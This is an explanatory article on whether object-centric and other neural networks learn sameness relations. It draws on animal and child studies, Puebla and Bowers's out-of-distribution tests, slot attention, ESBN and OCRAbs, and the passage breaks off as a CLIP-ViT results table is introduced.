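# Guillermo Puebla and Jeffrey Bowers on whether object-centric neural networks learn visual relations

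## Sameness as a test of relational reasoning in animals and networks

Guillermo Puebla and Jeffrey Bowers are cognitive scientists who study whether artificial neural networks can learn relations, especially sameness. Puebla is an assistant professor at the Universidad de Tarapacá in Chile and was previously a postdoctoral researcher with Bowers at the University of Bristol. They claim that a network can sort images into "same" and "different" almost perfectly but have learned only how its training shapes look, so it fails on other kinds of shapes. Puebla and Bowers (2022) made this case about standard image networks in *Can deep convolutional neural networks support relational reasoning in the same-different task?*, and in 2025 they extended it to object-centric networks, which represent a scene as separate objects.

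We recognise a shape by its features. A network that labels photographs of dogs, for example, has learned which edges and textures go with "spaniel". Sameness doesn't depend on particular features. Two red circles are the same, and so are two blue triangles, though the circles and triangles look nothing alike. Anyone who understands sameness can therefore recognise it in shapes they have never seen. As Puebla said in Nautilus' *Same or Different?* (2021), once you grasp a relation, "you can apply it to whatever comes to ...".

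The choice of test images is therefore decisive. Suppose researchers train a network on pairs of wobbly black outlines, then test it on new pairs generated by the same procedure. This is an in-distribution test. If the network has learned some regularity that separates the two classes only among such outlines, it will score as well as a network that has learned the relation, however many more outlines the researchers test. An out-of-distribution test keeps the rule but changes the kind of shape, say to arrows or filled blobs, so the accidental regularity stops working. The results can still mislead in two ways. A network might fail because it cannot process the new images at all, or pass because some cue simpler than the relation still works on them. Such cues have long been a problem in research on animals.

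### Premack's three tasks

In 1983 the psychologist David Premack distinguished three tests that all seem to measure whether an animal or child understands sameness. In match-to-sample, the subject sees one object, such as a red circle, and has to choose another red circle over a blue square. In the same-different task, the subject sees a pair, such as two cups or a cup and a shoe, and has to give one response for "same" and another for "different", first with training pairs and then with new ones. In relational match-to-sample, the subject sees a pair such as two circles and has to choose between two triangles and a square beside a star. The right answer is the triangles, which don't share a shape with the circles, so the subject can only match the pairs by the relation within each.

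*Learning same and different relations* (Gentner, Shao and colleagues, 2021) argues that match-to-sample requires no concept of sameness. Choosing X after seeing X may require only a strong feeling of similarity. The same-different task requires more, because the subject has to classify a single pair. In relational match-to-sample, the subject has to encode the relation in the sample and in each alternative, then compare them.

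Fewer species pass the harder tasks. Pigeons, macaques, honeybees and ten-month-old human infants pass match-to-sample. Pigeons fail the two-item same-different task. Rhesus macaques can learn it, but when one team moved its trained macaques on to relational match-to-sample, none performed above chance after 10,000 trials. Six of 28 baboons reached 80% correct on that task, after 15,400 to 32,100 trials, and Gentner and colleagues also mention two hooded crows and two parrots that passed after long training on other matching tasks.

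Chimpanzees do better on tests of sameness if they have learned symbols. Premack's chimpanzee Sarah, who used plastic chips as words, including chips for "same" and "different", got every trial right, while chimpanzees without symbol training stayed at chance. Accounts differ on how many chimpanzees Premack tested. Gentner and colleagues describe Sarah and four untrained chimpanzees, while Shivaram, Shao and colleagues, in *The Role of Language in Forming the Concepts Same and Different* (2026), count three trained and two untrained. A later study found that four symbol-trained chimpanzees, including Sarah, passed within 96 trials and that one without such training had not passed after 128, though one animal is a small control group.

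Children go through a similar sequence. Two-year-olds fail the standard same-different task. Three-year-olds fail relational match-to-sample without help, but pass a version with only "same" samples after an experimenter teaches them to label pairs "same" or "different". Four-year-olds may need no help. Shivaram and colleagues gave 79 of them eight trials with no training or feedback, and the children chose the relational match 66 to 68% of the time (chance was 50%). In a second experiment, 31 children did 16 trials each and averaged 72%. Those who used "same" or "different" to explain both of the choices they had to justify averaged 98%, against 58% for those who used neither word. The first experiment had found no significant link between using these words and accuracy.

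Other laboratories disagree about the age. Kroupin and Carey found four-and-a-half-year-olds below chance on the unaided task, and Hochmann and colleagues put the average age of success at five and a half, even with practice trials. Shivaram and colleagues suspect that the materials explain the difference, since they used simple, familiar triangles and circles and the other teams used complicated shapes that children had not seen before. If they are right, the look of the shapes affects four-year-olds' performance too, which is a reason for caution about requiring a network to perform equally well whatever the shapes look like.

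### The relation or a simpler cue

Papers on neural networks tend to treat the animal evidence as settled. Kim, Ricci and Serre (2018), in *Not-So-CLEVR*, list primates, birds, rodents and insects as animals that learn abstract relations and transfer them to new objects. This may overstate the evidence for bees. The task that Gentner and colleagues credit bees with passing is match-to-sample, and on their analysis a bee could pass it by responding to the likeness between what it sees and what it remembers, without representing any relation.

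Entropy, a measure of how varied a collection is, complicates tests of sameness in pigeons. Pigeons that fail with two items can tell an array of sixteen identical icons from an array of sixteen mixed ones. They seem to respond to the variety of the whole display, which differs much more between large arrays than between pairs. Sixteen distinct items have an entropy of 4 bits and two distinct items have 1 bit, while identical items have 0 bits in either case. Three-year-old children also pass with arrays and fail with pairs. Shivaram and colleagues argue that the gap between 0 and 1 bit is too small for a child to pick up in eight trials without feedback. Researchers still disagree about whether thousands of trials could teach a pigeon to detect it.

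The duckling evidence has drawn the most direct challenge. Martinho and Kacelnik (2016), in *Ducklings imprint on the relational concept of "same or different"*, exposed newly hatched mallards to a pair of moving objects that were either the same or different in shape or colour. The ducklings learned the relation without rewards and later preferred to follow new pairs that showed it. Hupé (2017), in *Comment on "Ducklings imprint on the relational concept of 'same or different'"*, replied that a statistically more robust analysis of the same data puts the conclusion in doubt.

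Martinho-Truswell, McGregor and Kacelnik (2019) raised a rival explanation in *Ducklings imprint on chromatic heterogeneity*. They used single cubes that were either one colour or a patchwork of colours. Of twelve ducklings raised on patchwork cubes, ten moved more towards a new patchwork cube than towards a plain one in their first test. This preference was gone by the fifth test, and ducklings raised on plain cubes behaved like ducklings with no exposure. Since there was no second cube to match, ducklings can evidently imprint on variety alone. The 2016 ducklings could have done so too, though this study does not prove that they did. Martinho-Truswell and colleagues accept that ducklings that seem to respond to sameness may be responding to symmetry or heterogeneity.

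### How the question reached neural networks

Most of the networks are convolutional. They pass small learned filters over an image, layer after layer, and use the result to classify it. Researchers have usually tested them on the Synthetic Visual Reasoning Test (SVRT), a set of 23 problems that Fleuret and colleagues published in 2011. Each problem requires a yes-or-no judgment about black outline shapes on a white background. In problem 1, an image counts as "same" if its two shapes are identical except for their position.

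Kim and colleagues trained nine convolutional networks, with two to six convolutional layers, on all 23 SVRT problems. The networks learned many of the spatial problems, such as judging whether one shape is between two others, but did uniformly worse on problems that required judging whether shapes were the same. On the hardest of these, the best network was not clearly above chance after a million training images, whereas people in the original SVRT study had needed about six examples.

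Because the problems also differ in their images, Kim and colleagues next built a test that used the same images for two questions. Each image contained small random checkerboard patterns, and a network had to judge either whether the patterns lay side by side or one above the other, or whether two of them were identical. It learned the layout question almost immediately in every run. It often failed to learn the identity question at all, and once the canvas was larger than 60 pixels a side, more than half of the ten runs stayed at chance. Larger patterns did not have this effect, even though they allow far more possible items. Kim and colleagues suspected that the networks learn "subtraction templates", filters that subtract one patch of the image from another, and that they need a separate template for each relative placement of the two items. A bigger canvas allows more placements and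 so requires more templates. On this account, the network does compare the items, but it has to learn the comparison separately for each arrangement.

Two further experiments tested ways to reduce networks' difficulty with sameness. The first used the relation network, a design by Santoro and colleagues that compares every pair of positions in the image's feature map. Kim and colleagues trained it to judge sameness with coloured shapes, each time leaving out one of twelve combinations of colour and shape. It reached about 90% accuracy on the training images but stayed at chance on the missing combination, even though it had seen that colour and that shape in other combinations.

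They then tried a Siamese network, in which two copies of the same network each receive one object and a final stage compares their outputs. The strain almost disappeared, and the network learned within 5 million images at every canvas size. They had separated the objects by hand, however, and did not present this as a real solution. They also measured only how easily the network learned its training images, so the result does not show how it would handle another kind of shape.

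Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines*, thought the conclusion about convolutional networks was premature because the networks that failed had been shallow. Nautilus reported that accuracy on the SVRT same-different task rose above 90% with ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer network. Adeli, Ahn and Zelinsky (2023), in *A brain-inspired object-based attention network for multiobject recognition and visual reasoning*, cite accuracies above 99% on problem 1 for ResNet networks and chance-level accuracy for the shallower AlexNet. Lack of depth had therefore been a large part of the problem, but these tests were all in-distribution.

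### Puebla and Bowers's six simulations

Puebla and Bowers made nine new datasets that follow the same rule as problem 1, whose images form the Original dataset, but use other shapes. They scored networks by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a network rates a randomly chosen "same" image as more likely to be "same" than a randomly chosen "different" image. A score of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect. The measure is lenient because it does not penalize a network for misplacing its cut-off between the two answers on unfamiliar images. They called scores from 0.7 to 0.8 acceptable and anything lower poor.

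In simulation 1, Puebla and Bowers trained the networks on 28,000 images from the Original dataset and tested them on 5,600 images from each of the ten sets. They ran ten copies of each network, all with prior training on photographs or sketches. The table gives the results for the best ResNet-50 version and the better of two relation networks.

| Test shapes | Description | ResNet-50 | Relation network |
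|---|---|---|---|
| Original | SVRT outlines, new images | above 0.9 | above 0.9 |
| Irregular | irregular polygons | 0.8 or more | 0.8 or more |
| Regular | regular polygons | 0.8 or more | 0.8 or more |
| Open | irregular polygons with a gap in the outline | 0.8 or more | 0.8 or more |
| Wider line | irregular polygons, outline two pixels wide | 0.7 to 0.8 | 0.8 or more |
| Scrambled | a regular polygon beside its copy or a cut-up version | 0.7 to 0.8 | 0.8 or more |
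| Filled | irregular polygons in solid black | poor | 0.7 to 0.8 |
| Random colour | irregular polygons with a coloured outline | poor | poor |
| Lines | two open squares joined into one winding line | poor | poor |
| Arrows | arrows with one or two heads | poor | poor |

Scores were higher when the test images more closely resembled the training images. Both designs had little trouble with irregular polygons but failed when the same polygons had a coloured outline. ResNets of 18 to 152 layers showed the same overall pattern, so adding layers did not solve the problem.

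Training on one kind of shape may provide too little variety. In simulation 2, the networks were trained on nine of the ten sets and tested on the tenth. Scores rose, and the relation network reached 0.8 or more on every set except lines and arrows. Every network still did poorly on lines and scored around 0.7 on arrows.

Simulation 3 tested whether the networks simply could not process the unfamiliar images. They learned sameness from the Original dataset alone, but also practised judging, on all ten datasets, whether the lower shape lay to the left or right of the upper one. They judged position almost perfectly, so they could evidently locate the shapes. Both ResNets were still poor at sameness on lines and arrows, as was the relation network on arrows. When the second task was instead to identify which dataset an image came from, sameness scores dropped, and the relation network reached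 0.8 only on the Original dataset. Simulation 4 combined the position task with training on sameness in every dataset but one. Sameness scores on the left-out dataset were between 0.7 and 0.8 for arrows and scrambled shapes, and still poor for lines.

In simulation 5, Puebla and Bowers trained the networks on all the earlier image sets and tested them on four new ones. The networks' same-different judgments were acceptable for rectangles but poor for straight lines, connected squares and connected circles, though their left-right judgments on the same images were again near perfect. The poor result on connected squares is informative because these are the shapes from the lines set, which was now part of the training, with one horizontal stroke added. In most errors, the networks judged different shapes to be the same.

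That bias suggests that a network might have some notion of sameness but apply it too loosely. In the sets where the networks did worst, a "different" pair often consists of the same parts in another arrangement, with arrowheads turned round or a large and a small circle swapped. This cannot fully explain the errors, since colour alone lowered performance in simulation 1, and by simulation 5 the training included plenty of near-misses. Still, the study had no human participants, so it does not measure how hard these particular images are for people.

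Puebla and Bowers concluded that same-different relations are beyond current convolutional networks. Funke, commenting to Nautilus on an earlier round of their experiments, agreed that the networks were not generalising but advised caution about saying that such networks in general cannot learn the concept. *Convolutional Neural Networks Can (Meta-)Learn the Same-Different Relation* (2025) supports that caution. It reports success with meta-learning, in which a network trains across many small tasks so that it can learn new ones quickly.

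In simulation 6, Puebla and Bowers tested the Siamese network out of distribution for the first time. Each of its two channels, built on ResNet-50 or ResNet-152, received one object. After training on irregular polygons alone, both versions scored between 0.7 and 0.8 on arrows and did poorly on lines and scrambled shapes. Separating the objects was not sufficient, and Puebla and Bowers suggested that a network may also need to represent the relation apart from the objects in it. But with the wider training mix, the score on connected squares rose from poor to above 0.8, a gain that none of the extra training in simulation 5 had produced. The experimenters had separated the objects themselves, and they wrote that a satisfactory solution would have to extract the objects from the image automatically, which is what object-centric networks are designed to do.

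## Puebla and Bowers's case: networks that find objects still miss relations

An object-centric network with one description per object can compare the descriptions directly, wherever the objects lie, so it should not need a new template for every arrangement. If all the descriptions share a format, the same comparison should work on both arrows and wobbly outlines. Puebla and Bowers tested whether it does in *Visual Reasoning in Object-Centric Deep Neural Networks*, released as a preprint in 2024 and published in the journal Neural Networks in 2025. The figures that follow come from the preprint.

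In earlier work, *Generalization and robustness implications in object-centric learning*, Dittadi, Papa and colleagues (2022) had found that object-centric representations generally held up well when the objects themselves changed, for example when one object had an unfamiliar colour or texture. Results varied much more when the whole image changed, for example through cropping. An unfamiliar kind of shape is a change to the objects, so these findings gave some reason to hope that the networks would cope with it.

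### Slot attention step by step

Two of the six object-centric networks in the study use slot attention, which Locatello, Weissenborn and colleagues introduced in *Object-Centric Learning with Slot Attention* (2020). Researchers still build on the method, which *When Slots Compete* (2026) describes as a learned form of soft k-means clustering. In soft k-means, each point can belong partly to several groups, and each group's centre moves as its membership changes.

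A convolutional network first turns the image into a grid of feature vectors, one for each position, and adds information about where each position is. The slots are a fixed number of further vectors, which start with random values. Each should end up describing one object or the background. Every round of slot attention then has five steps:

1. Learned linear maps turn each slot into a query, and each position's feature vector into a key and a value.
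2. The dot product of a key and a query, divided by the square root of their length, gives a score for how well that position matches that slot.
3. At each position, a softmax function turns the scores into weights that sum to 1 across the slots. With two slots and scores a and b, the first slot's weight is eᵃ / (eᵃ + eᵇ).
4. Each slot receives an average of the values from all positions, weighted by its share of each position.
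5. A gated recurrent unit, a small network that learns how much of an old vector to keep, combines this average with the slot's previous contents.

The third step makes the slots compete. If one slot takes a larger share of a position, less is left for the others, so two slots cannot both take the whole of the same object.

Suppose an image contains two identical circles, one on the left and one on the right. Each position in the image has two features, the first high on the left and the second high on the right. Positions in the left circle have the features (2, 0), and those in the right circle have (0, 2). Slot A starts at (1, 0.5) and slot B at (0.5, 1). To keep the arithmetic short, we use the features as both keys and values and the slots as queries, without scaling. Each slot is then replaced by its weighted average of the features.

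The left circle scores 2 × 1 + 0 × 0.5 = 2 with slot A and 2 × 0.5 + 0 × 1 = 1 with slot B. Slot A's weight is e² / (e² + e¹), or 0.73, and slot B's is 0.27. For the right circle, the weights are reversed. Slot A becomes 0.73 × (2, 0) + 0.27 × (0, 2) = (1.46, 0.54), and it starts the next round with this value.

| Round | Slot A's share of left circle | Slot A's share of right circle | Slot A afterwards | Slot B afterwards |
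|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.27 | (1.46, 0.54) | (0.54, 1.46) |
| 2 | 0.86 | 0.14 | (1.73, 0.27) | (0.27, 1.73) |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.05 | (1.90, 0.10) | (0.10, 1.90) |

The slots started with only a small difference between them, but they have now divided the image almost completely. This division depends on information about position. If the features described only shape, the two circles would have identical scores and the slots could never separate them. That would be a serious handicap in a task where half the images contain two copies of one shape.

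Locatello and colleagues used three rounds of slot attention. In their tests without labels, a decoder redrew the image from the slots, and they trained the whole system to reduce the errors in the redrawn image. On rendered scenes with up to six objects, the resulting groups scored 98.8% on a standard measure of agreement with the true objects, compared with 60.4% when an ordinary small network replaced slot attention. The method can clearly find objects, but this measure does not test whether a network can relate them.

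### The networks

SA-RN is the simplest extension of slot attention in the study. It passes every ordered pair of slots through one small network, adds up the outputs and feeds the total to another network, which produces the answer. Puebla and Bowers included it to test how much slots alone would help. OCRAbs, by Webb and colleagues, also starts from slots, but it reduces each pair to a measure of similarity. A transformer, which is a network that relates all its inputs to one another, then uses these measures to produce the answer.

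Vaishnav and Serre (2023) took another approach with *GAMR*, whose controller moves attention from one location to another and stores what it finds in memory. Another module relates the stored items. After training only on SVRT problem 1, GAMR scored 84.9% on a problem that requires judging whether four shapes form two identical pairs.

OCRA looks at an image in a series of glimpses, which are blurrier when they cover a wider area, and gradually redraws what it has seen. Adeli and colleagues found that its accuracy on problem 1 fell from 99.1% to 92.1% without the feedback connection that lets the first object influence how the network processes the second. They also tried a version of Puebla and Bowers's 2022 test, training on nine kinds of shape and testing on four new ones, and OCRA beat an 18-layer ResNet on most of the new shapes.

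The remaining two are vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and relate every patch to every other. Messina, Amato and colleagues introduced RViT in *Recurrent Vision Transformer for Solving Visual Reasoning Problems* (2021). It puts a small convolutional network in front of a transformer and runs the transformer repeatedly with the same weights. RViT reached 99.6% on problem 1 with 28,000 training images, while a standard vision transformer stayed at 50%. A version with a plain convolutional front end scored 59.5% without repetition and 99.9% with it. CLIP-ViT is a standard vision transformer already trained to match images to captions.

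Neither transformer has a component designed to separate objects. Puebla and Bowers included them because vision transformers trained without labels tend to group the features of an object together. They are "object-centric" in a looser sense, so a failure by either transformer is weaker evidence about the value of separating objects than a failure by SA-RN.

### Four tasks and thirteen kinds of new shape

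Puebla and Bowers first ran a small pilot, reported in *The role of object-centric representations, guided attention, and external memory* (2023). It used only the same-different task, with ten runs of each network. Slot attention, GAMR and OCRA tended to do better than ResNet-50 on the shapes where ResNet-50 was least accurate, but no network was highly accurate on every set.

The main study added match-to-sample, relational match-to-sample and a new task called second-order same-different. In the new task, each image shows one pair of shapes above another. The network has to answer "yes" if both pairs are "same" or both are "different", and "no" otherwise. Like relational match-to-sample, the task requires comparing relations, but it uses four shapes instead of six.

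For each task, Puebla and Bowers trained ten copies of every network, from different random seeds, on the Original dataset alone. They used 28,000 training images for each of the two simpler tasks, 98,000 for the second-order task and 196,000 for relational match-to-sample. They stopped training early if a network reached 99% accuracy on held-out images of the same kind.

Nine of the 13 out-of-distribution sets used the kinds of shape from the new test sets in the first 2022 simulation, and the other four used kinds of shape from the fifth simulation. The table gives the mean accuracy over all 13 sets, where guessing would score 50%.

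| Network | Match-to-sample | Same-different | Second-order same-different | Relational match-to-sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 65.1% | 68.9% | 66.3% | 62.6% |
| GAMR | 81.2% | 79.8% | 72.3% | 69.2% |
| CLIP-ViT | 72.2% | 72.7% | 71.8% | 70.7% |
| OCRAbs | 83.4% | 73.9% | 65.4% | 62.5% |
| OCRA | 86.4% | 75.9% | 60.7% | 55.5% |
| RViT | 81.7% | 67.5% | 49.8% | 50.0% |
| SA-RN | 81.7% | 67.2% | 50.0% | 50.0% |

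The match-to-sample task gives the best evidence that separating objects helps. All seven networks scored about 99% on new images from the Original dataset, but all six object-centric networks beat ResNet-50 on the unfamiliar shapes, by 7 to 21 percentage points. Prior training can hardly explain this, because ResNet-50 had already learned from a large collection of photographs, while OCRA, GAMR, RViT and SA-RN had no prior training. But OCRA, the best network, reached high accuracy on only six of the 13 sets.

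The advantage was smaller on the same-different task, and RViT and SA-RN fell slightly below ResNet-50. SA-RN's result is more informative because SA-RN relies on slots and a generic way of relating them. The shapes that caused trouble also varied by network. GAMR did worst on filled shapes. CLIP-ViT did well on those but fell short of high accuracy on seven other sets. If filled shapes were inherently hard to compare, CLIP-ViT should have had trouble with them too. The failures seem to depend on how each network represents the new shapes, as Puebla and Bowers would expect if none of the networks had learned the relation itself.

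Some of the drop between these two tasks may simply reflect a misplaced cut-off. In the same-different task, a network needs a cut-off for how alike two shapes must be to count as the same, and one learned from wobbly outlines may be wrong for arrows. Match-to-sample needs no cut-off, because the network only has to pick the candidate that is more like the sample. This study reports accuracy, which depends on the cut-off, whereas the 2022 study used a score that does not.

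### Networks that never learned the harder tasks

Some low scores in the last two columns reflect a failure to learn the task, not necessarily a failure to generalise. RViT and SA-RN stayed at about 50% on both harder tasks even when the test images came from the Original dataset. Under the same conditions, OCRA reached only 75.8% on the second-order task and 63.4% on relational match-to-sample. These networks therefore had little or nothing to carry over to new shapes.

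ResNet-50 learned both, scoring 99.0% and 93.3% in-distribution. Puebla and Bowers also count four object-centric networks that did not score high in-distribution on relational match-to-sample. The fourth is OCRAbs by elimination, since they treat GAMR and CLIP-ViT as the two successes. The best evidence about generalisation on the hardest task therefore comes from three networks, one of which is the baseline.

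GAMR's lead over ResNet-50 shrank from 16 points on match-to-sample to 6 or 7 on the harder tasks. CLIP-ViT's lead did not shrink overall: it was 7 points on match-to-sample, 4 on the same-different task, 5.5 on the second-order task and 8 on relational match-to-sample. This does not fit well with a simple account in which object separation helps less as relations become more complex, though CLIP-ViT's extensive prior training makes it a poor test of that account.

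### Attention to the objects

To check whether the networks used the objects, Puebla and Bowers made attribution maps, which estimate how much each pixel contributed to an answer. They used integrated gradients, a method that adds up how sensitive the answer is to each pixel as the image fades in from black. ResNet-50's maps covered much of the image, with some emphasis on the shapes. The maps for RViT, OCRA, GAMR and OCRAbs concentrated on the shapes. SA-RN's did too, though its maps for the same-different and second-order tasks included more of the background. CLIP-ViT's maps were more diffuse.

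RViT and SA-RN focused on the shapes in relational match-to-sample but performed at chance, so finding the shapes was not enough for them to learn the relation. The maps are less informative about whether the networks separated the shapes from one another. A network could ignore the blank background and still blend the shapes together. The maps would not reveal this, and they show only sample images, without an overall score.

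### More varied training

In a fifth simulation, Puebla and Bowers repeated the varied-training test from their 2022 study, with nine kinds of shape for training and the same four new kinds for testing. They used ResNet-50 and the two networks they describe as best overall. The preprint's text lists these as GAMR and RViT, but the results and training curves are for GAMR and CLIP-ViT. CLIP-ViT also has the second-highest average across the four tasks, while RViT's average is below ResNet-50's, so "RViT" looks like a mistake.

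The networks learned most of the mixture well, but ResNet-50 did not learn lines well in any task except match-to-sample, and neither ResNet-50 nor GAMR learned filled shapes well in relational match-to-sample. On the four new kinds of shape, GAMR and CLIP-ViT did best at match-to-sample, but CLIP-ViT's accuracy dropped clearly on the other tasks. GAMR was the best overall, though it scored well below its level on familiar shapes. Its lowest scores were on the second-order task and relational match-to-sample.

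In every task, CLIP-ViT met the 99% stopping rule after one pass through the training images. Its result therefore shows that high accuracy on nine kinds of shape does not guarantee success on a tenth, but leaves open whether longer training on the mixture would have helped.

### Whether the tasks get harder as they do for animals

Puebla and Bowers liken GAMR's pattern of scores to the order of difficulty found in animals and children. In the first four simulations, GAMR's accuracy fell from match-to-sample to the same-different task and again to relational match-to-sample, although the first drop was only 1.4 points. The accuracy of OCRA and OCRAbs fell more steeply in the same order. ResNet-50 did better on the same-different task than on match-to-sample, and CLIP-ViT's four averages were within 2 points of one another. The preprint's statement that all the networks did significantly worse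 on the two harder tasks is therefore too strong.

Where accuracy fell, compounded errors may explain part of the drop. Puebla and Bowers do not calculate this effect, but it follows from the rules of the tasks. A network answers the second-order task correctly if it judges both pairs correctly or both wrongly, because two errors cancel out. If it judges each pair correctly with probability p, and its errors are independent, its expected accuracy is p² + (1 − p)². GAMR scored 79.8% on single pairs, so its expected accuracy on the second-order task is about 68%. It actually scored 72.3%.

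The same formula applies to relational match-to-sample if the network judges all three pairs independently and guesses whenever it gives both candidates the same label. GAMR's expected score is again 68%, and its actual score was 69.2%. The extra judgements alone could therefore explain its loss of accuracy, without any special difficulty in comparing relations.

The averages cannot settle the matter because they don't show how accuracy differed between test sets. A network that judged single pairs perfectly on half the sets and was right 60% of the time on the others would average 80%, but its expected second-order score would be 76%, not 68%. GAMR may therefore have lost some accuracy in comparing relations, beyond the effect of compounded errors. Only a calculation for each test set would show how much. Compounded errors would lower an animal's score too, so a shared order of difficulty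 is weak evidence that the tasks are hard for animals and networks for the same reason.

The failures on single pairs remain. Puebla and Bowers conclude that separating objects is not enough for a network to generalise relations, and that performance on new images still depends mainly on the surface features of the shapes. GAMR, the best network they tested on the same-different task, focused on the shapes but still misjudged about one in five of the unfamiliar pairs.

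## The opposing case: networks can learn sameness

Other researchers think networks can learn a relation of sameness that carries over to new shapes, given the right design, pretraining or training method. Taylor Webb and colleagues make the case for design. A network that can access the features of its training objects tends to learn those features, so Webb and colleagues withhold the features from the part that produces the answer.

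### Comparing objects without passing on their features

Webb, Frankland and colleagues (2023), in *The Relational Bottleneck as an Inductive Bias for Efficient Abstraction*, define a relational bottleneck as any mechanism that lets only relations pass from perception to reasoning. If a scene contains objects x₁, x₂ and x₃, the reasoning part receives only r(x₁, x₂), r(x₁, x₃) and r(x₂, x₃), where r is some comparison of two objects. This works for any task that can be solved from comparisons alone, such as the same-different task, which needs only one.

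Webb, Sinha and Cohen (2020), in *Emergent Symbols through Binding in External Memory*, had already built such a network, the Emergent Symbol Binding Network (ESBN). It receives images one at a time, with one object in each, and handles each image in five steps:

1. An encoder turns the image into a vector.
2. The network takes the dot product of this vector with the vector of each earlier image in its memory.
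3. Beside each earlier vector, the memory holds a tag written by a separate recurrent network, the controller. The dot products determine how much of each tag the network retrieves.
4. The controller receives the retrieved tags and a confidence value based on the dot products. It never receives the image vectors.
5. The memory stores the new image vector beside a new tag.

When the second image of a same-different problem arrives, the memory holds only one earlier image, so the network retrieves the same tag whether or not the images match. The controller can distinguish the two cases only by the confidence value.

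Suppose the encoder gives a circle the vector (3, 1) and a square the vector (1, 3). The dot product for two circles is 3 × 3 + 1 × 1 = 10, while for a circle and a square it is 3 × 1 + 1 × 3 = 6. Suppose it also gives two shapes that were not in the training images, an arrow and a star, the vectors (−3, 1) and (−1, 3). The dot product is again 10 for two arrows and 6 for an arrow and a star. A controller that has learned to answer "same" at 10 and "different" at 6 will therefore classify these new pairs correctly.

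The example works because all four vectors have the same length. A shape with the vector (1, 1) would score only 2 with itself. ESBN deals with this by normalising the vectors before comparing them. For each feature, it subtracts the average over the images in the problem and divides by the standard deviation. The circle and the square become (1, −1) and (−1, 1), which score −2. Two identical images both become (0, 0) and score 0, whatever they show.

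Webb and colleagues tested ESBN on small pictures of 100 Unicode characters. It scored at least 95% on the same-different task with characters absent from its training, even when it had trained on only two. It did as well on relational match-to-sample and two pattern-completion tasks after training on five characters. None of the six other designs they tried could generalise from so few characters.

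### What ESBN compares

Puebla and Bowers found that ESBN could not learn the same-different task from their Original dataset. To find out why, they put each shape in its own image, as ESBN requires, and made two versions of the dataset, one with every shape centred and one with the shapes in random positions.

ESBN learned the centred version in fewer than 20 passes through the training images and generalised perfectly to all the out-of-distribution sets. It could not learn the shifted version at all. In the centred version, two "same" images are identical in every pixel, so any encoder will give them identical vectors. Training left ESBN's encoder unchanged and altered only the controller.

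They then tested the networks trained on centred shapes on pairs of random noise images, in which the second image was a copy of the first with between 0 and 1,000 pixels inverted. The networks' estimated probability of "same" was almost 1 for exact copies and almost 0 once a single pixel differed. Puebla and Bowers concluded that ESBN compares whole images rather than the objects in them, and that its success on the Unicode characters came from this shortcut.

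The normalisation step could explain such a sharp switch, though Puebla and Bowers do not discuss it. Suppose inverting one pixel changes an image's vector from (3, 1) to (3.01, 1.01). After normalisation, the two vectors are (−1, −1) and (1, 1), which score −2, the same as the circle and the square. With only two images in a problem, normalisation removes all information about the size of the difference. A shifted copy of a shape would then score as "different" unless the encoder gave it exactly the same vector as the original.

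The noise test is less damaging than the failure on shifted shapes. "Same" in these tasks means identical apart from position, so a shifted copy should count as "same" but an image with one inverted pixel should not. ESBN's perfect score on the centred shapes also shows that an out-of-distribution test can be too easy. Every set contained the same shortcut, so changing the kind of shape could not expose it.

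Webb's group had already answered a similar criticism from Vaishnav and Serre, who found that small shifts and noise impaired ESBN and several other designs. Webb, Mondal and Cohen (2023), in *Systematic Visual Reasoning through Object-Centric Relational Abstraction*, accepted that ESBN could be brittle and pointed out that it assumes something else has already separated the objects. But ESBN also needs its objects aligned, and Puebla and Bowers reject this defence because each shape in their test was already alone in its image.

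### Adding slots to the comparison

Webb and colleagues designed OCRAbs to work on whole scenes. It computes two vectors for each slot, one for the object's features and one for its position. Separating them should let two identical shapes in different places have similar feature vectors.

For feature vectors z₁ and z₂, the comparison is (z₁W · z₂W)w. The learned matrix W determines which features count. If the first number in each vector described shape and the second described colour, W could set the second to zero, and a red circle would then match a blue one. The dot product is a single number, and multiplying it by the learned vector w gives a vector that a transformer can use. If the dot product is 10 and w is (0.2, −0.1), the result is (2, −1). OCRAbs then adds the positions of the two objects so that the transformer can match each comparison to its pair.

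In the hardest test, Webb and colleagues trained OCRAbs on problems made from five Unicode characters and tested it on the other 95. Each image contained several characters, with small random shifts. They also removed or replaced parts of the network. The table gives accuracy on two tasks, relational match-to-sample and identity rules. Identity rules involves completing patterns such as ABA. Guessing scores 50% on the first task and 25% on the second.

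| Version of OCRAbs | Relational match-to-sample | Identity rules |
|---|---|---|
| Full network | 85.3% | 92.8% |
| Slots go straight to the transformer, with no comparison step | 74.8% | 81.2% |
| A small general-purpose network replaces the comparison step | 63.6% | 76.6% |
| A learned layer with one output replaces the dot product | 50.7% | 48.1% |
| A fixed grid of image patches replaces slot attention | 56.6% | 84.4% |
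| No pretraining of slot attention | 58.7% | 53.5% |

The single number that represents each pair evidently has to be a comparison, since the version with a learned number did no better than guessing on relational match-to-sample. But the version with no comparison step still reached 74.8%, so the bottleneck accounts for about ten points of the full network's score. Pretraining the slots made a larger difference.

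Puebla and Bowers say their results directly contradict the claim that OCRAbs represents abstract relations, since it did no better than ResNet-50 on relational match-to-sample with unfamiliar kinds of shape. However, Webb and colleagues had pretrained slot attention on 180,000 images of other Unicode characters, so their 95 test characters were new but belonged to a familiar kind. Puebla and Bowers instead used slot attention pretrained on SVRT outlines, then tested the network on arrows and solid black polygons. The bottleneck removes features only after the network has encoded the objects, so if it encodes a solid polygon badly, the dot product compares bad encodings.

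Webb's group has since worked mainly on larger problems. OCRAbs compares every pair of objects, and its transformer then relates every pair to every other pair, so computation grows with the fourth power of the number of objects. Mondal, Cohen and Webb (2024), in *Slot Abstractors*, reduced this to the square of the number of objects. In their network, the objects' features determine only how strongly the objects attend to one another, while the information passed between them starts from their positions. The network can also handle several relations at once, and they applied it to puzzles with more than 100 objects and to photographs. Their five test datasets do not include Puebla and Bowers's shapes, so it is not yet known whether the newer design handles those any better.

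### Pretraining on captioned images

A standard network may need no special comparison step if it has already learned enough about images. Tartaglini, Feucht and colleagues tested this with ResNet-50 and a vision transformer in *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations* (2023, revised 2025). They fine-tuned each pretrained network on the same-different task, continuing its training with new images. Each training set had 6,400 images and used one of four kinds of object: SVRT-style outlines, handwritten characters, coloured and textured shapes, or photographs of objects.

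The table gives the median accuracy of CLIP-ViT, the version of the transformer pretrained on captioned images, over five runs.

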